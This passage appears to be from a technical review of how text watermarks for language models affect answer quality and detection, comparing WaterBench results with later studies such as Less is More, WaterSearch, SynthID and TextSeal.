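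On the long-form questions, all six watermark settings they compared scored between 21.2 and 21.9, about the same as unwatermarked Llama 2 in WaterBench. Detection strength varied far more. The p-value, the probability of a detection score that high without a watermark, was about 0.035 for the soft watermark at δ = 1 and 8 in a billion for HeavyWater. On Copen, HeavyWater's p-value was about 0.5, so the detector had practically no evidence of a watermark. HeavyWater's good quality score on Copen therefore can't be compared with WaterBench's scores at strength 0.95, where the detector had to find the watermark in most of the short answers.

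## How much quality the watermarks cost

Every watermark in WaterBench's main comparison greatly reduced the quality of the text. The table shows each model's overall quality score, followed by its AlpacaFarm win rate in percent.

| Model and strength | No watermark | Hard | Soft | Fixed-list | V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 0.95 | 28.3 / 54.7 | 10.1 / 1.1 | 10.7 / 0.6 | 9.1 / 0.2 | 11.2 / 0.9 |
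| Llama 2 7B, 0.7 | 28.3 / 54.7 | 18.4 / 17.3 | 18.6 / 19.0 | 14.5 / 4.1 | 19.5 / 17.0 |
| Llama 2 13B, 0.95 | 26.7 / 69.2 | 11.6 / 3.7 | 11.2 / 6.0 | 6.3 / 0.4 | 11.1 / 1.6 |
| InternLM 7B, 0.95 | 23.3 / 21.5 | 6.6 / 0.8 | 6.5 / 0.3 | 6.2 / 0.5 | 8.9 / 0.5 |

At strength 0.95, the smaller Llama 2 model's overall score fell by 60 to 68 percent, depending on the scheme. It won 2 to 9 of the 805 AlpacaFarm comparisons, compared with about 440 without a watermark. The other two models' scores fell by similar percentages. At strength 0.7, the drop was 31 to 49 percent. The watermarks barely affected speed. Tu and colleagues measured 0.028 to 0.030 seconds per token with and without them.

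AlpacaFarm accounts for about a third of the lost points. With V2 at strength 0.95, the overall score falls by 17.1 points, and 6.0 of these come from the sharp drop in AlpacaFarm's win rate. The average score on the other eight tasks also halves, from 25.0 to 12.5.

At strength 0.7, the measured loss of quality depends on the metric. The hard, soft and V2 watermarks lowered the ROUGE-L score on long answers to short questions by only 9 percent, but they cut the win rate on AlpacaFarm by about two-thirds. ROUGE-L probably gives only a small penalty for flaws that make GPT-4 reject an answer. Human annotators also noticed the damage, giving the watermarked answers win rates similar to GPT-4's.

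### Repetition, misspellings and an invented answer

The published samples, all from the smaller Llama 2 at strength 0.95, illustrate the low scores. When asked how fast mining adds to the world's gold, the model with the soft watermark wrote a sentence or two and then repeated "In recent history" until it reached the length limit. With the fixed-list watermark, it kept repeating "Ghana supplies".

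Tu and colleagues suggest two causes. One is that the watermark lowers the probability of the token that ends the text. At γ = 0.1, a green list that changes at every position includes this token about one time in ten. A fixed list includes it at every position or at none, and if at none, the answer will almost never stop by itself.

The other cause is a loop in the green lists. When each list depends on the previous token, a repeated phrase brings back the same lists in the same order. The same tokens are green again, so the model tends to repeat the phrase again. Sander and colleagues describe a similar loop in Gumbel-max.

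Many samples are also full of misspellings. The hard watermark turned "the nationality" into "tge nationalit", probably because the piece that would have finished the word was on the red list. Lists had odd symbols, such as asterisks or hyphens, in place of the usual bullet points.

With the fixed-list watermark, Llama 2 invented a fact in one case. Asked for the nationality of a man named Tadashi Kato, it answered that he was from Hawaii, while the reference answer is Japan. Without a watermark, it replied that it had no access to personal information. Tu and colleagues think that watermarking may bypass constraints the model learned in safety training. This sample is weak evidence for that, because the question is harmless and the model still declined to answer, in garbled English, with each of the other three watermarks.

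### Whether V2 preserves quality best

Tu and colleagues conclude that V2 preserves quality best of the four watermarks. It has the highest overall score in three of the table's four rows, but on the larger Llama 2 the hard watermark scores highest and V2 comes third.

The conclusion also conflicts with the design of V2. In these experiments, V2 differs from the soft watermark only in its detector, so with the same γ and δ the two should produce text of equal quality.

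The paper contains three such matched pairs. In the following table, the first score in each cell is for the soft watermark and the second is for V2:

| Model and settings | Short factual answers | Long answers to questions | Reasoning and code | Summaries | AlpacaFarm | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, γ = 0.25, δ = 15 | 4.7 / 11.2 | 13.0 / 13.3 | 19.3 / 13.9 | 12.2 / 11.6 | 0.6 / 0.9 | 11.0 / 11.2 |
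| Llama 2 7B, γ = 0.75, δ = 15 | 13.8 / 14.9 | 19.4 / 19.4 | 20.6 / 25.1 | 20.2 / 19.7 | 19.0 / 17.0 | 18.6 / 19.5 |
| InternLM 7B, γ = 0.1, δ = 10 | 6.2 / 11.0 | 7.6 / 7.6 | 10.6 / 15.8 | 4.6 / 5.5 | 0.3 / 0.5 | 6.5 / 8.9 |

On long answers and summaries, the two are about equal, as they should be. The large gaps are in the two categories with short answers, and they don't always favour V2. On InternLM, over 90 percent of V2's lead comes from Copen (the concept test) and LCC (the code task).

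The standard deviations in the appendix, all 0.5 or less, are almost certainly on the wrong scale: they describe the spread between individual answers scored from 0 to 1, while the averages next to them run from 0 to 100. For a task that an answer either wins or loses, the standard deviation of single results is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the win rate. A win rate of 54.7 percent gives 0.50, exactly the figure in the paper, and the formula also reproduces the other four AlpacaFarm figures. The deviations therefore don't measure how much a score would change if someone repeated the experiment, so their small size doesn't rule out chance as an explanation for differences between scores.

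After conversion, scores within each of the two short-answer categories have a standard deviation of about 20 points for both watermarks. With 400 answers per category, the standard error of each average is about 1 point. The first pair's gaps of 6.5 and 5.4 points are still four to five times the standard error of the difference, so the choice of questions can't easily explain them. The overall scores have a standard error of about 0.3, so V2's lead of 0.5 over the soft watermark in the main results could easily be due to chance.

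The detection rates also suggest that the texts differed. In the first pair, the detector found 95.5 percent of the soft watermark's short factual answers but only 83.8 percent of V2's. WinMax includes the whole text among the stretches it checks, so it never gives a lower score than the ordinary count. If the texts had been alike, V2's detection rate would have been about the same or higher.

Different secret keys are a possible explanation. With LeftHash, the list for the first word of an answer depends on the last token of the prompt. Most of the prompts end with the same end-of-turn marker, so under a given key nearly every answer starts from the same green list. If "true" is not on that list, the model can hardly ever give that one-word answer to a true-or-false question. In the samples, the answer to such a question began with "Sure thing" under both the hard and soft watermarks, and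 with "true" under V2 and the fixed-list watermark. If this is the cause, adding more questions won't make the result more reliable, because they all share the same green list. A fair test would repeat the benchmark with several keys.

The fixed-list watermark's last place is better supported, since it has the lowest overall score in every row of the main table. On the smaller Llama 2 at strength 0.95, it has the same γ and δ as the soft watermark but scores 5.2 on long answers and 7.2 on summaries, compared with the soft watermark's 9.9 and 10.2. This is probably because the model can hardly ever use the same nine-tenths of the vocabulary throughout the text. That restriction matters less in a short answer. On Copen, the fixed-list watermark scores 25.3, close to the unwatermarked model's 30.0 and well above the soft watermark's 13.8.

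### Long answers with larger green lists

Hoang, Le and colleagues (2024) argued in *Less is More* that there is no need to watermark the very short answers that led WaterBench to use such strong settings. They reran only the four tasks with long reference answers, using the smaller Llama 2, and chose settings with a detection rate of at least 99 percent.

Combining their results with WaterBench's shows how much the hard watermark's damage depends on the size of the green list. The losses are in ROUGE-L, compared with the unwatermarked model:

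| γ | Source | Loss on answers to questions | Detected | Loss on summaries | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Tu and colleagues | 43% | 99.8% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | Hoang and colleagues | 22% | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 0.75 | Tu and colleagues | 9% | 100% | 14% | 91.8% |

For answers to questions, tripling the green list reduced the quality loss by almost four-fifths without making the watermark harder to detect. Most of the quality loss in these answers at strength 0.95 was therefore unnecessary for detection. For summaries, detection fell slightly at γ = 0.75 but did not fall at 0.5.

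The other established schemes in Hoang and colleagues' tests lost more, between 33 and 51 percent, with δ still at 10 or 15. The fixed-list watermark again did worst. Hoang and colleagues' own scheme watermarks only the token that follows a certain kind of word, such as a verb or a determiner ("the", "a"), and the detector checks only those positions. Because the model chooses all other tokens freely, this scheme lost only 11 to 22 percent, even though the green list at the marked positions held just 5 percent of the vocabulary. They did not run AlpacaFarm, so it is unclear whether a judge would have noticed this loss.

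### Unbiased watermarks in the appendix

A result in an appendix to the WaterBench paper weakens its main message. Tu and colleagues tested two unbiased watermarks on the smaller Llama 2. The better-detected one had a detection rate of 64.6 percent and a quality score of 29.1, slightly above the 28.3 of the model without a watermark. The four main schemes at strength 0.7 had detection rates only about five or six percentage points higher, but their quality scores were between 14.5 and 19.5. Detection rates near 70 percent therefore do not require a large loss of quality.

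On AlpacaFarm, where the contrast is clearest, the detector flagged 87.8 percent of the unbiased watermark's answers, and their win rate was 63.2 percent. For V2 at strength 0.7, it flagged 94.0 percent of answers, and the win rate was 17.0 percent.

The comparison is not quite fair, since the researchers did not match the watermarks' strengths and used a different kind of detector. This detector compares how probable the text is with and without the watermark and, as Wu and colleagues point out, depends on the language model, unlike the green-list detectors. Its threshold guaranteed a p-value below 0.0005, which is weaker than the theoretical 3 in 100,000 at z = 4, although the detector flagged none of the reference answers.

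An unbiased watermark shouldn't improve answers, yet the win rate rose from 54.7 percent to about 63 percent with both versions. With 805 questions, a rise this large is unlikely to be chance. Something else may have changed between the runs, such as the version of GPT-4 used as judge, but the paper gives no explanation. The main finding doesn't depend on this rise, because the better-detected version would still have an overall score of about 28.2 if its win rate were 54.7 percent.

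### The same test on newer models

Llama 2 and InternLM date from 2023. Lin and colleagues ran the benchmark, with their extra code task, on Qwen2.5, a newer model with 7 billion parameters. Their tables also list the older models, but they copied those models' baseline scores on the nine original tasks from the WaterBench paper, so only the Qwen results are an independent test.

On Qwen2.5 the ranking changed, except that the fixed-list watermark was still last. The soft watermark had the highest overall score with 17.6, followed by the hard watermark with 14.2, V2 with 14.0 and the fixed-list watermark with 12.6. The soft watermark led only because of two tasks with short answers, Copen and HotpotQA. Without them, the hard watermark would lead with an average of 15.5, and the soft and V2 watermarks would be almost level at 12.4 and 12.5.

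With watermarks, Qwen2.5's win rates on AlpacaFarm ranged from 4.4 to 13.3 percent, higher than Llama 2's at the same strength but still very low. Lin and colleagues did not publish scores for Qwen2.5 without a watermark, so readers can't calculate from their tables how much the watermarks lowered quality. The settings are no gentler than WaterBench's, with δ at 12 for the soft and fixed-list watermarks and 15 for V2.

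They also tried the soft watermark on two larger and newer models, again with δ = 12. With the watermark, Qwen3-14B scored 23.6 overall with a win rate of 16.9 percent, and Qwen3-32B scored 16.7 with a win rate of 4.0 percent. The detection rates also differed, at 93.1 and 97.4 percent, and the larger model had less room for long inputs, so its lower score doesn't show that watermarks harm larger models more. Again, there are no unwatermarked scores for comparison.

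These tests evaluated WaterSearch, a method for reducing the loss of quality. For each stretch of text, the model writes one version without a watermark and four with different green lists. The program then picks a version that is close to the unwatermarked one and has many green tokens. Across three models, this raised the overall score by an average of 5.5 points. With V2 on Llama 2, it raised the average over the nine original tasks from 11.2 to 16.2, still far below the unwatermarked model's 28.3. Part of the gain may come from an easier detection threshold. WaterSearch flags a text at a p-value of 0.01, which in theory allows far more false positives than a z-score of 4.

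### Small losses with gentler watermarks

Studies that use a smaller δ or an unbiased scheme on newer models find much less damage. Wu and colleagues measured quality on 1,000 news summaries and 1,000 translations from Romanian. For translations they used BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation. They tested detection separately, on texts of about 500 tokens by three small models from 2024, with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent:

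| Watermark | Summaries (ROUGE-1) | Translations (BLEU) | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1 | 20.2 | – |
| Soft, δ = 1 | 37.5 | 19.9 | 68.6% |
| Soft, δ = 2 | 36.2 | 17.9 | 94.0% |
| SynthID | 37.8 | 20.4 | 94.7% |

SynthID, an unbiased watermark that Google uses in its Gemini models, and the soft watermark at δ = 2 both come close to WaterBench's 95 percent detection rate and lose at most 11 percent in quality. But the detection rates are for long texts only and the quality scores come from other tasks, so the results don't show how much quality a single text loses at a given watermark strength. Being unbiased also doesn't guarantee good results. ITS-Edit, one of the unbiased schemes by Kuditipudi and colleagues, scored only 18.0 on translation.

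Wu and colleagues also generated 1,000 answers to each of ten prompts under one fixed key. The average BLEU score for a prompt shifted by 2.5 points with SynthID and 2.0 points with the soft watermark at δ = 2, compared with 0.1 between two runs without a watermark. Because the shifts can go in either direction, an unbiased watermark can consistently worsen answers to one prompt and improve those to another while barely changing the average over many prompts.

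Sander and colleagues tested a much stronger model, Qwen 3.5 with 27 billion parameters, on twelve benchmarks of mathematics, code, knowledge and common sense. Their watermark, TextSeal, is a version of Gumbel-max that switches at random between two keys, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. At a temperature of 0.6, the average score was 70.6 both with and without the watermark. At a temperature of 1.0, which makes the model's choices more random and the watermark stronger, the average was 69.1 with the watermark and 69.3 without.

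The only visible loss was on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, where the score fell from 97.0 to 93.3 percent at the lower temperature, a difference of six problems. In every program that failed only with the watermark, the model had left out a line that imports a standard component. When the researchers repeated some of the benchmarks with other random seeds and keys, the scores varied as much as they had between watermarked and unwatermarked text.

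TextSeal's comparison of 6,000 pairs of answers limits how large a hidden loss of quality could be. Most pairs ended in a tie, and the watermarked answers had a net lead of 0.4 percentage points, with a 90 percent confidence interval from −0.6 to +1.4. On 6,000 questions from the same two collections, with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B and answers averaging about 150 tokens, the detector found 63.3 percent of the watermarked answers at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. That rate is below even WaterBench's weaker level of 70 percent, so these results don't show that TextSeal could reach 95 percent on such answers without a loss of quality.

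Sander and colleagues identify reduced variety as the drawback of their method. A reader won't notice it in a single answer, but someone who asks for several drafts to pick the best may find them too similar.
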